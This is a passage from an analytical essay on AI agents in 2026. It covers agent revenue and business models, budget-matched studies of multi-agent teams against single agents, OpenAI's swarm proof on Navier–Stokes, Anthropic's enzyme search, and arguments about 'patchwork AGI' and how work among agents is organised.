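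Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, as Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, divided among 3.64 billion daily users, comes to about $6 per user each month. A subscriber paying $20 a month would bring in well above that. If Meta took 3 percent of each purchase, a free user would have to spend about $200 a month through Muse to match that $6, and more in North America, where Meta's advertising revenue per user is well above its world average. Zuckerberg expected large profits to take several years and planned to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

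### What the revenue figures separate

If agents had replaced models as the thing customers buy, company accounts ought to show it. They mostly don't divide revenue that way.

Anthropic has come closest. When it raised money in February 2026, it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, of which Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion, or about 18 percent. That share may have changed a lot since then. It also understates how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from agents, because the rest includes tokens sold to companies such as Cursor for their own agents.

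Salesforce told investors in December 2025 that its agent product, Agentforce, was bringing in more than half a billion dollars a year, a little over 1 percent of the company's revenue. Salesforce does not sell bare models, so the figure shows how agents compare with its older software but not with model access. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, compared with more than 450 million seats for the office software it works in. A Copilot seat covers both ordinary chat and agents, so the number does not separate the two.

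OpenAI's subscriptions make it hard to split revenue between agents and model access. A Plus subscription now covers chat, coding and a Dot, with no separate price for any of them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some subscribers can also spend their allowance inside other companies' apps. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog in October that Anthropic had begun to give subscribers paying $100, $200 or $500 a month the same amount in expiring credits for its programming interface, and that OpenAI had followed with nearly the same offer. When a customer pays $200 and receives both an agent and $200 of model access, any division of the payment between the two would be an accounting choice.

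In a study published in December 2025, OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz reported that programming had grown from about 11 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace early that year to more than half. Much of that growth probably came from coding agents, but tokens are a poor guide to how many people use agents, since one agent can process far more text than a person chatting. The data therefore support the claim that agents use most of the tokens, at least among the developers who use OpenRouter, but don't show how many customers think of themselves as buying an agent.

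### Renting the model and owning the harness

Several people in the industry have drawn a stronger conclusion from these products. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said in June 2026 that the model is no longer the product. Perplexity has built much of its business on other developers' models, so it would benefit more than most companies if he were right.

*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) turns the claim into advice for companies that use AI. Stephen Messer argues that the best open models have nearly caught up with the closed ones while remaining far cheaper, and that the large developers will try to keep customers by other means. He compares this to Oracle's databases. SQL, the language for querying a database, is a public standard, so a company could take its SQL elsewhere. But Oracle also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, which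 ran faster and did more. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and had to pay to rewrite them all if they wanted to leave. By the same logic, a company can replace its model fairly easily, but the instructions, memories and approval rules it has built up inside a seller's harness would be expensive to move.

Messer supports this with a chart in which the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rises from 68 to 81 percent. The caption credits Messer and names no survey, but the figures appear to come from an Andreessen Horowitz survey of about 100 large companies, published early in 2026. That survey counted models a company was only testing as well as those in use, so a firm that runs its agents on Claude and has a few people trying Gemini and an open model would be in the 81 percent.

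Even a stricter count would not show that the model no longer matters. If models were interchangeable, a company would have little reason to use three suppliers and could buy from the cheapest. Buying from several suggests that the company finds their models good at different things, or that it wants protection against losing one, as Cursor did when OpenAI threatened to cut it off. That protection depends on a harness that accepts more than one model, so Messer's advice is sound on that point. He also has an interest in it, as a co-founder of Collective[i], which sells AI for business forecasting and which the article presents as a good example.

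In *The Harness Is the Company* (2026), Shrivu Shankar goes further and predicts that every company selling software as a service will become a harness around a model. He uses "harness" to include the firm's knowledge, its permissions and even its staff, whose judgement would be used where it was most needed. He thinks firms should own the top level, which decides what to make and reviews the results, and plug in other companies' agents for particular jobs. Shankar has worked on this at the security company Abnormal, which built what it calls an agent employee, and he concedes that it is still quite difficult to trust agents with the top level. He expects this to change as developers train models on planning and review. If it does, models will probably absorb much of the top level, the part of the harness he most wants companies to own.

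### The objection that nobody can sell an agent

In *You Can't Sell an Agent*, Tim Kellogg argues that the model, harness and memory together make up perhaps 10 percent of what a business needs. Buying an agent doesn't settle who receives its work, who handles the cases it can't, who answers for its mistakes or who explains them to an auditor. He sees the product as a redesigned way of working, which suits a consultancy better than a software company because every customer needs a different one.

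Kellogg's main evidence is Copilot, which he describes as excellent for individual tasks but stuck at 10 to 15 percent of seats in use after two years. He cites surveys without naming them, and his 10 percent for the agent's share of a deployment is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He also maintains his own open-source harness (an agent running in it ghostwrote the essay) and recommends specialists who understand both agents and the customer's trade, so people like him would do well in the market he describes. But the worked example supports him on one point, because the 100 disputes that the agent could not resolve cost as much as its whole fee, and that cost depends on how well the supplier has arranged for a person to take over.

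OpenAI seems to accept part of the argument. At the launch of Dots it previewed "specialist agents", each with its own identity and credentials for a single job such as processing invoices. Customers have to start with a small pilot, in which OpenAI's engineers help define what the agent is responsible for. This is the consulting work Kellogg has in mind, though he thinks large AI companies like OpenAI are badly placed to do it. It is unclear whether OpenAI can do this for thousands of customers, because adding engineers is much harder than adding agents.

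The objection is weak for personal agents because one person has no reporting lines to redesign. Ortiz set up her Dot by tapping a tab in an app she already had. If agents are becoming products that people buy ready-made, the shift is happening faster among individuals than among companies.

The advice to rent the model also doesn't match what the sellers of the best-known agents do. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all train the models inside their agents, and Cursor's owner, SpaceX, trains its own too. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo of OpenAI wrote that the company wants to become the "underlying operating system for enterprise automation", which would give a model developer control of the layer that Messer tells companies to keep for themselves. Salesforce and ServiceNow do sell agents that run on other companies' models, but they already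 had the customer records that their agents work on.

A developer that trains its own model has an advantage when it charges a flat price. It pays only for the computing, while a rival that rents the model also pays its supplier's margin on every attempt, including failed ones. When a new model needs half the tokens for a task, the developer can use the saving to offer a cheaper plan, as OpenAI did with Dots in December. The rival gets the saving only if its supplier, which may also be its competitor, passes it on.

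## 2026: whether a team of agents beats one agent on the same budget

A collective should count as its own unit only if it achieves something that one agent could not on the same budget. Ten agents will often do better than one, but they cost about ten times as much. A single agent could also use the extra money to think for longer, or to make several separate attempts and keep the best or most common answer.

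*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents, though the gains levelled off as the group grew. But many studies compared teams only with a single attempt by one agent, so the early claims for teams are hard to judge.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reexamined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which the team had beaten a single agent's one attempt. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent also got several attempts. A study by Choi and colleagues is the clearest case. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt scored 67.0 percent, a debate among five agents scored 71.5 percent, and a majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate scored 74.7 percent. The debate therefore required more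 computation than the vote and lowered the score.

The 53 cases can't be used to estimate how often teams fail, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and most of the 53 lost advantages were small enough to have been chance in the first place. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also sensibly proposes that anyone who says a team helps should compare it with separate agents that use at least as many resources. Under the same rule, an alternative that does equally well with fewer resources is enough to show that the team doesn't help.

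### When every agent has the same information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five team designs on questions that required linking several facts. The single agent and each team got the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason, not counting the prompt or the final answer. Team members had to share their allowance. The team designs included a planner with a chain of workers, a debate, and a judge that chose among independent answers.

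With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent across four models and two sets of questions, and debate, the best team design, averaged 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens the gap almost closed, with the single agent at 42.6 percent and the best team design at 42.3. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning under any design.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that team members write after reading *C*. Then

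*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose a fact from the original but can't add one. The inequality guarantees an advantage only to an ideal reader, however, and real models handle long or messy text imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the chain of workers. At 70 percent, the chain did better. They tested only text questions without tools, so the result says little about teams that divide up a search of the outside world.

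Agents can also spread mistakes by talking to each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7 percent using about 19,600 tokens, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 percent using about 14,000, a difference that could be chance. But after the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent when five agents answered separately.

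In a simple model of debate, each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. Accuracy moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, the limit is two thirds, so agents that start at 50 percent improve and agents that start at 80 percent get worse. Better models may also be better at resisting bad arguments, which would lower *b* and raise the limit.

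*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on tasks that use tools. It compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computation the same. The best design depended on the task, and the gains from teams levelled off once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a benchmark. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

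Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive such limits from finite context windows, the information lost in messages, and the tendency of similar agents to make the same mistakes. An agent with a window of 200,000 tokens can read at most 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, so a larger group needs intermediaries that shorten the reports again. Voting can make up for some of the loss. If three agents are each right 52 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 53 percent of the time, which increases their edge over chance by half. Voting brings no improvement if messages lose a third of that edge, or if the agents always make the same mistakes. A team can beat one agent on the same budget only if its performance grows faster with the number of agents than one agent's performance grows with extra computation. Liu and colleagues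 tested the theory in simulations, not with working teams of language models.

A team of agents can do worse than one agent even when each member knows something the others don't, which is when teams should have more to gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence about four candidates among five agents. After debating, they chose the right candidate only 18.2 percent of the time, worse than guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time. Every agent shared all of its unique evidence in only 6 percent of cases. A team handling an invoice dispute would fail in the same way if the only agent that had read the delivery note never mentioned it.

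### Coding teams and what they cost

The company Cohere tested teams on a much larger kind of task. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) used ProgramBench, in which agents get a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and have to write a program that behaves the same way. A lead agent could assign planning, coding or checking to workers. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and the much cheaper Luna. In the results below, all agents had detailed instructions and each lead waited for its workers to finish.

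| Agent or team | Score out of 100 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One Terra agent | 47.1 | $0.16 |
| Terra lead, Terra workers for planning | 50.9 | $0.39 |
| Terra lead, Terra workers for everything | 53.6 | $0.94 |
| One Sol agent | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers for planning | 60.1 | $0.40 |
| Sol lead, Sol workers for planning | 63.4 | $1.12 |
| Sol lead, Sol workers for everything | 63.1 | $2.29 |

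Teams beat single agents running the same model, but cost three to seven times as much. Samway and colleagues did not match the budgets, so we can't tell from most of these results whether three separate Sol attempts would have done as well as one $1.12 team. But the table includes two comparisons at nearly equal cost. A single Sol agent did much better than a Terra team when each cost about 39 cents. A Sol lead with cheap planners scored 2.4 points higher than a single Sol agent and cost two cents more.

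Workers helped most by planning, because the agents had to discover what the original program did. More planners could try more commands and report back, while the lead still wrote the code. When Luna workers wrote code themselves, the team scored lower than one Sol agent. On another benchmark, Commit0, where agents start with an outline of the code, having workers write the code was best.

The largest team, with one Sol lead and 16 Luna planners, scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents and cost 70 percent less. Some of that saving arises because the all-Sol team cost more than it needed to. It could have achieved the same score at half the cost by using its workers only for planning.

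A good lead agent matters more than good workers. Replacing a Terra lead with Sol, while keeping the same Luna workers, raised the score by about 15 percent. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) similarly found that teams of small models could beat much larger single models on tasks that rely on tools, and that most of the difference came from the coordinating agent's capacity. But a lead also has to delegate. In Samway and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 rarely did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated readily but gained nothing from it.

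### Sharing a discovery

Agents can all work on the whole problem at the same time and share what they find, instead of each getting a part from a lead agent. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared folder in which they recorded results and failures. No agent had a special role, and each was supposed to adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

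The test used ARC-AGI-3, whose 25 public games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules. A team of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents finished a game in 8.0 percent of trials. When five agents worked separately, at least one finished in 2.2 percent of trials, and matching the team's rate took 33 separate agents. The team used about twice as many tokens as the five separate agents, but the 33 agents used nearly five times as many as the team.

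The whole gain came from a few games, since teams of five finished only four of the 25. On the game LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while the team succeeded 65 percent of the time. On another game, the team finished in 15 percent of trials, while a single agent given as many moves as the whole team, five times the usual number, never finished. But when the five agents had to share the usual number of moves for one agent, they did worse than a single agent. Coordinating sets teams back at the start, which Park and colleagues call a "coordination tax," and with a small budget they never make up the loss.

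The records of a packing task show how sharing helped. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible box. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most squares already filled, but its program was slow. Another agent rebuilt the idea from the description alone and made it fast enough for a thorough search, and a third extended the rule to count the walls of the box. This team of three scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 single runs with the same time limit. (There were 20 team runs, so both groups used 60 agents.)

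### Ten teams of ten

Park and colleagues compared a team with the same number of separate agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked whether a large group should be divided into several teams in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). They used 12 long tasks whose results a program could score, including proving theorems, speeding up code for graphics chips and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Each agent ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours, or six hours on one of the tasks. Members of a team could post findings to a shared forum, but nobody assigned them work.

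The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain over all 12 was 27 percent. Much of this comes from one theorem-proving task, on which the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain would be about 12 percent.

The reason small teams win is mostly statistical. When only the best result counts, it helps to have a high average, but it also helps to have many varied attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, then for *B* agents in teams of *k*

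expected best ≈ *μₖ* + *σₖ* √(2 ln(*B*/*k*))

where *μₖ* is the average score of a team of *k*, *σₖ* is the standard deviation of those scores, and *B*/*k* is the number of teams. Separate agents are teams of one. They provide the most attempts, but each attempt has a low average. If everyone joins a single team, *B*/*k* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the expected score is just the average for a team of that size.

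Graph Node Classification shows the trade-off. In this task, agents write a program that sorts the points of a network into categories. The square root overestimates the expected maximum for groups this small, so the calculation below uses the exact value for 100 or 10 draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Expected maximum | Predicted best | Measured best |
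|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 2.51 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 1.54 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The prediction is about 82 for the agents (52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8) and about 92 for the teams (79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5). Fewer attempts and less variation lower the teams' prediction by about 16.5 points relative to the agents', but their higher average raises it by 26.9.

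The formula correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does badly when scores are far from a bell curve. On a task about placing advertisements, some failed runs made the standard deviation of the separate agents' scores very large, so the formula overestimated their best result and predicted that teams would do 28 percent worse. The teams did slightly better. The measured result for ten teams also comes from only 10 or 11 team runs per task.

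The budget in this study was agent-hours, not tokens. Team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task, so a buyer who pays by the token would get more separate agents for the same money. Teams would still win on Graph Node Classification. Even at the highest ratio, the price of ten teams would buy 220 separate agents, whose expected best result is only about 85 by the same calculation.

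Spending the money on running one agent for longer would also have added little. An agent's average score on this task rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between the sixth and twelfth hours. A team of two agents averaged 57.4 after six hours, but the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6, so the benefit of a team that small came from having a second attempt. Communication clearly helped with ten agents, where a team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1.

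### Large teams and managers

Wang and colleagues tried single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the score fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 every time, by 8 to 30 percent, probably because of how agents copy each other. In one run with nine agents, after one found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but it can make a large team settle on one idea too early, while ten separate teams can each settle on a different one.

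The evidence on very large teams is limited. Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100 agents only once or twice on each task. At that size, the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest 100, so a better forum might have helped these teams. Ten was not always the best size, since two teams of 50 both got perfect scores on Graph Node Classification.

Teams with a manager did worse than both flat teams and separate agents on the three tasks that Wang and colleagues compared. In the managed teams, one agent assigned all the work and collected the reports, and the others could not contact one another. Workers had to wait for instructions, and a discovery reached the others only if the manager passed it on. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while flat teams averaged 76.5.

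Yet all the coding teams at Cohere had a lead, and many of them did well. The difference may be that the parts of a program have to fit together, so it helps if one agent knows the whole design, whereas agents looking for the best answer to an optimisation problem can try incompatible ideas and keep only one. Samway and colleagues never tried a team without a lead, so their study can't settle the question. They did let workers send messages while working, which made no clear difference to Sol teams and lowered the score of Luna teams by up to 7.1 points.

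### A cheap team or a better model

The money for ten cheap agents could instead buy fewer agents running a better model. Wang and colleagues compared their Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol agents working separately on eight tasks. On a budget equal to the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four tasks when Qwen was priced by the cost of the chips it ran on, and on six when it was priced by the list price of its tokens. Sol's scores are high but vary little from run to run, so four extra attempts add little to the first.

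At Cohere, by contrast, a Terra team lost to one Sol agent at about the same cost. The difference in results is partly due to price. Terra costs at least half as much per token as Sol, while Qwen costs an eighth as much or less, so the same money buys a much larger Qwen team. The tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues did not test teams of Sol agents, which might have beaten both.

Teams seem to help stronger models less. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams led throughout on only three, and on one of these their lead shrank to 2 percent with 100 agents. Separate agents already did well on most of the other five. Teams may therefore be most useful on tasks that are still hard for the models available at the time.

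### Depending on a scorer

The gains from sharing discoveries and from running several teams both depend on scoring results reliably, so that agents know which teammates' ideas to copy and the buyer knows which team to keep. If the buyer in the Graph Node Classification example had to pick one of the ten teams at random, the expected score would fall from 95.1 to 79.0, and the money spent on the other nine would be wasted. Park and colleagues found no advantage for a team of two over two separate agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents may not be able to tell from the feedback which partial solution is better.

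A team can lose even when it has a scorer. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing programs together with proofs of their correctness, which the Lean proof checker can verify automatically. In one method, agents made separate attempts at the whole problem, and in the other, many agents divided the proof among themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1 percent of the problems with separate attempts and 66.7 percent with the divided proof, although the second method could use up to twice as many turns. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better with separate attempts, and only Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with the divided proof.

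Much office work has no such scorer. The supplier in the invoice dispute can't send the customer ten replies and keep the one that worked best.

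## 2026: thousands of agents on one task, and the case for the collective

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a mathematical proof that about 10,000 of its agents had found in 88 hours. It has become the best-known example for people who think the collective is the unit that matters. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it can't check a reply to a customer that way.

The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that such a "singularity" can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

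### How the agents shared the work

The fullest account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new model in training that was unusually good at mathematics, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems, a few other important problems and some easier ones.

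Every agent ran on this model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, of which two say that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and two say that it can break down. OpenAI's staff gave the opposing versions to separate groups so that the agents could try to prove both answers at once.

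One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once.

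The staff also encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group, which they put into new prompts for the other groups. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The successful group had received such prompts. It reached its result on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

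The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 270 messages per agent, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have done most of their thinking alone and reported occasionally. No agent could have followed the whole conversation. If messages averaged 100 tokens, a 200,000-token context window would hold 2,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI does not explain how agents chose which messages to read.

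Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？* describes agents with specific jobs, such as testing ranges of parameters or working out why an approach had failed. OpenAI's account mentions no such roles, so Leiphone's description is probably a reconstruction. But the article gives a plausible reason why many agents would help. In a construction like this one, a change that satisfies one condition can break another many steps later, and an agent that discovers this can keep the others from repeating the mistake.

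The agents also had a good starting point in a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's system relied heavily on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve several related problems, also relied heavily on that strategy. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method, but OpenAI denies that their work influenced its proof.

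OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. These estimates are rough because the agents ran on a stronger model that OpenAI did not sell. The Euler result must have cost much less, about $40,000 if its agents used tokens at the same average rate.

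### A search through DNA

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a discovery by a smaller swarm. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a very large DNA database for 21 hours and found a set of enzymes associated with a repeating pattern in DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new enzymes do.

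The case for a collective is weaker here. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent spotted the repeats "by eye". The other agents made it more likely that one would soon look in the right place. The 950 agents ran for 21 hours, and one agent would have needed up to two years and three months to do as much searching. The collective was much faster, but the discovery didn't require the agents to know anything together that one could not have found alone.

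It is also unclear how much people steered the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, doubts this. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

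### The same kind of result without a swarm

In November, mathematicians working with AI, alone or in groups of two or three, produced results at least as impressive as OpenAI's. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three of them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof that the Euler equations can produce a singularity with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for Navier–Stokes, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's because the official problem allows a force but doesn't require one. Alpöge alone, using an internal AI model, proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. This includes the original Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved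 math's greatest riddle*, 2026).

The unforced Navier–Stokes proof took a route that experts had thought might work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. An experienced mathematician can contribute by choosing such a route. People also do a lot of work on the text afterwards. When Alpöge and Buckmaster released some earlier results in September, Tao (2026) wrote that the two had spent weeks reworking arguments that had significant AI input into an acceptable form.

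These results show that problems of this difficulty can be solved without OpenAI's particular arrangement. They don't show that a single agent is enough, because one mathematician can run any number of agents, and Tao's post does not give the number. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof is over 250,000 pages long. At 500 tokens a page, that is 125 million tokens. An agent producing 40 tokens a second would need five weeks to write it out, even with no false starts. So it seems likely that Alpöge had several agents working in parallel, though he may have needed far fewer than 10,000.

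OpenAI's results don't isolate the effect of the number of agents either. Between the Euler proof and the Navier–Stokes proof, that number rose about a hundredfold, but the agents also got a solution to a related problem and an improved model. A fair test would give the same model and the same 130 billion tokens to agents that could not communicate, and to groups of different sizes. Controlled experiments with much smaller groups suggest group size could matter a good deal, since ten teams of ten did better than one team of 100.

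The clearest benefit of the swarm was speed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in as much time as one agent working for a century. But the benefit shrinks if part of the work has to happen in order. If that part is a share *s* of the total, *N* agents can finish at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one. With *s* at 1 percent, 100 agents are about 50 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents are about 99 times as fast. The extra 9,900 agents only halve the time. They may still be worth having if nobody knows which approach will work, because more attempts also improve the chance that one of them contains the necessary idea.

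### General intelligence as a patchwork

The theoretical case for the collective does not depend on 10,000 agents working on one problem. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. They call this "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as one very capable system.

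Their argument starts from the unevenness of AI systems, which can solve doctoral-level problems and then fail at trivial ones. Agents also differ in their tools and in the kinds of work their harnesses suit. An agent that can't do a task could hand it to another that can. If no agent can do the whole task, several could split it up and combine the results. To do this, agents need a way to find each other and exchange work, which is why Tomašev and colleagues consider shared protocols such as MCP so important.

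Suppose each agent can do a random fifth of all task types. If every task reaches an agent that can do it, a network of *n* agents can cover 1 − 0.8ⁿ of those types. One agent covers 20 percent and twenty agents cover about 99 percent, although no individual agent has improved. Better matching of tasks to agents could therefore quickly make a network much more capable, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change in time.

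They expect cost to push the market this way. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will use cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents will fill the gaps. OpenRouter traffic shows that buyers partly behave like this, but the cheap models they choose are mostly general ones. If installing and connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and any general intelligence will take longer to appear.

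Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report produced by four agents, none of which could have produced it alone. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

However, this is only because each agent lacks the others' tools. OpenAI's Deep Research has both a browser and Python, and writes such reports by itself. A stronger example would involve access that nobody can easily give to one agent. In a dispute over 20 missing cartons, the customer's agent might have the warehouse count, the supplier's agent the packing record and the carrier's agent the scans from each depot. The three companies probably wouldn't open all their records to one another, so their agents would have to exchange information to find out where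 the cartons went.

The Navier–Stokes swarm is not much of a patchwork either, since its agents ran on the same model with the same kinds of tools and differed mainly in their instructions and in what they had already tried. It shows that many similar agents can work together on a hard problem, but it is little evidence about whether a network of different, limited agents would form a general intelligence. The argument that it would gets weaker as single models become less uneven in their abilities.

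### Who organises the agents

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected people to design organisations of agents much as they design companies. In July 2025, *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, left open whether the "bitter lesson" would apply to work inside firms. The lesson, drawn from decades of AI research, is that more computation and learning tend to beat rules that experts write by hand. By October 2026, he had concluded in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had been wrong and that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do" (Mollick, 2026).

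His main evidence is OpenAI's swarm, whose coordination he calls "remarkably thin". He also reports that Codex started three agents when he asked it for ideas for his next essay, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences. But OpenAI's staff made some important decisions. They gave opposing versions of the problem to different groups, recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes a better bet, and arranged for ideas to move between groups. It is hard to know whether the agents would have done these things on their own.

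In December 2025, Xian, Gabison and colleagues took the opposite view in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, arguing that developers should draw on what human organisations have learned about control, delegation and accountability. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mollick is mostly writing about finding a good answer and Xian and colleagues about reliability. A swarm looking for a proof can fail thousands of times if it succeeds once, but a company paying invoices needs someone to be responsible for each payment, however well the agents organise themselves.

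If Mollick is right, his argument also supports the view that the model is the main unit. Until recently, developers had to write the rules for dividing work among agents. A model that learns to divide the work itself has taken over one more function of the harness. The collective would then be something a good model can produce when a task requires it.

That is roughly how collectives already reach customers. Mollick's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) describes giving a couple of sentences of instructions to an "orchestrator" agent in Claude Projects. The orchestrator created other agents, instructed them and passed their results back to him. He talked only to the orchestrator and didn't need to know how many other agents there were.

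Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (late November 2026) argues that companies have hardly begun to use AI collectively. Executives told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, though this is an impression, not a measurement. The gains tend to stay with those teams. He argues that a firm that gives each of its 10,000 employees a capable AI ends up with 10,000 separate accounts and gains nothing as an organisation.

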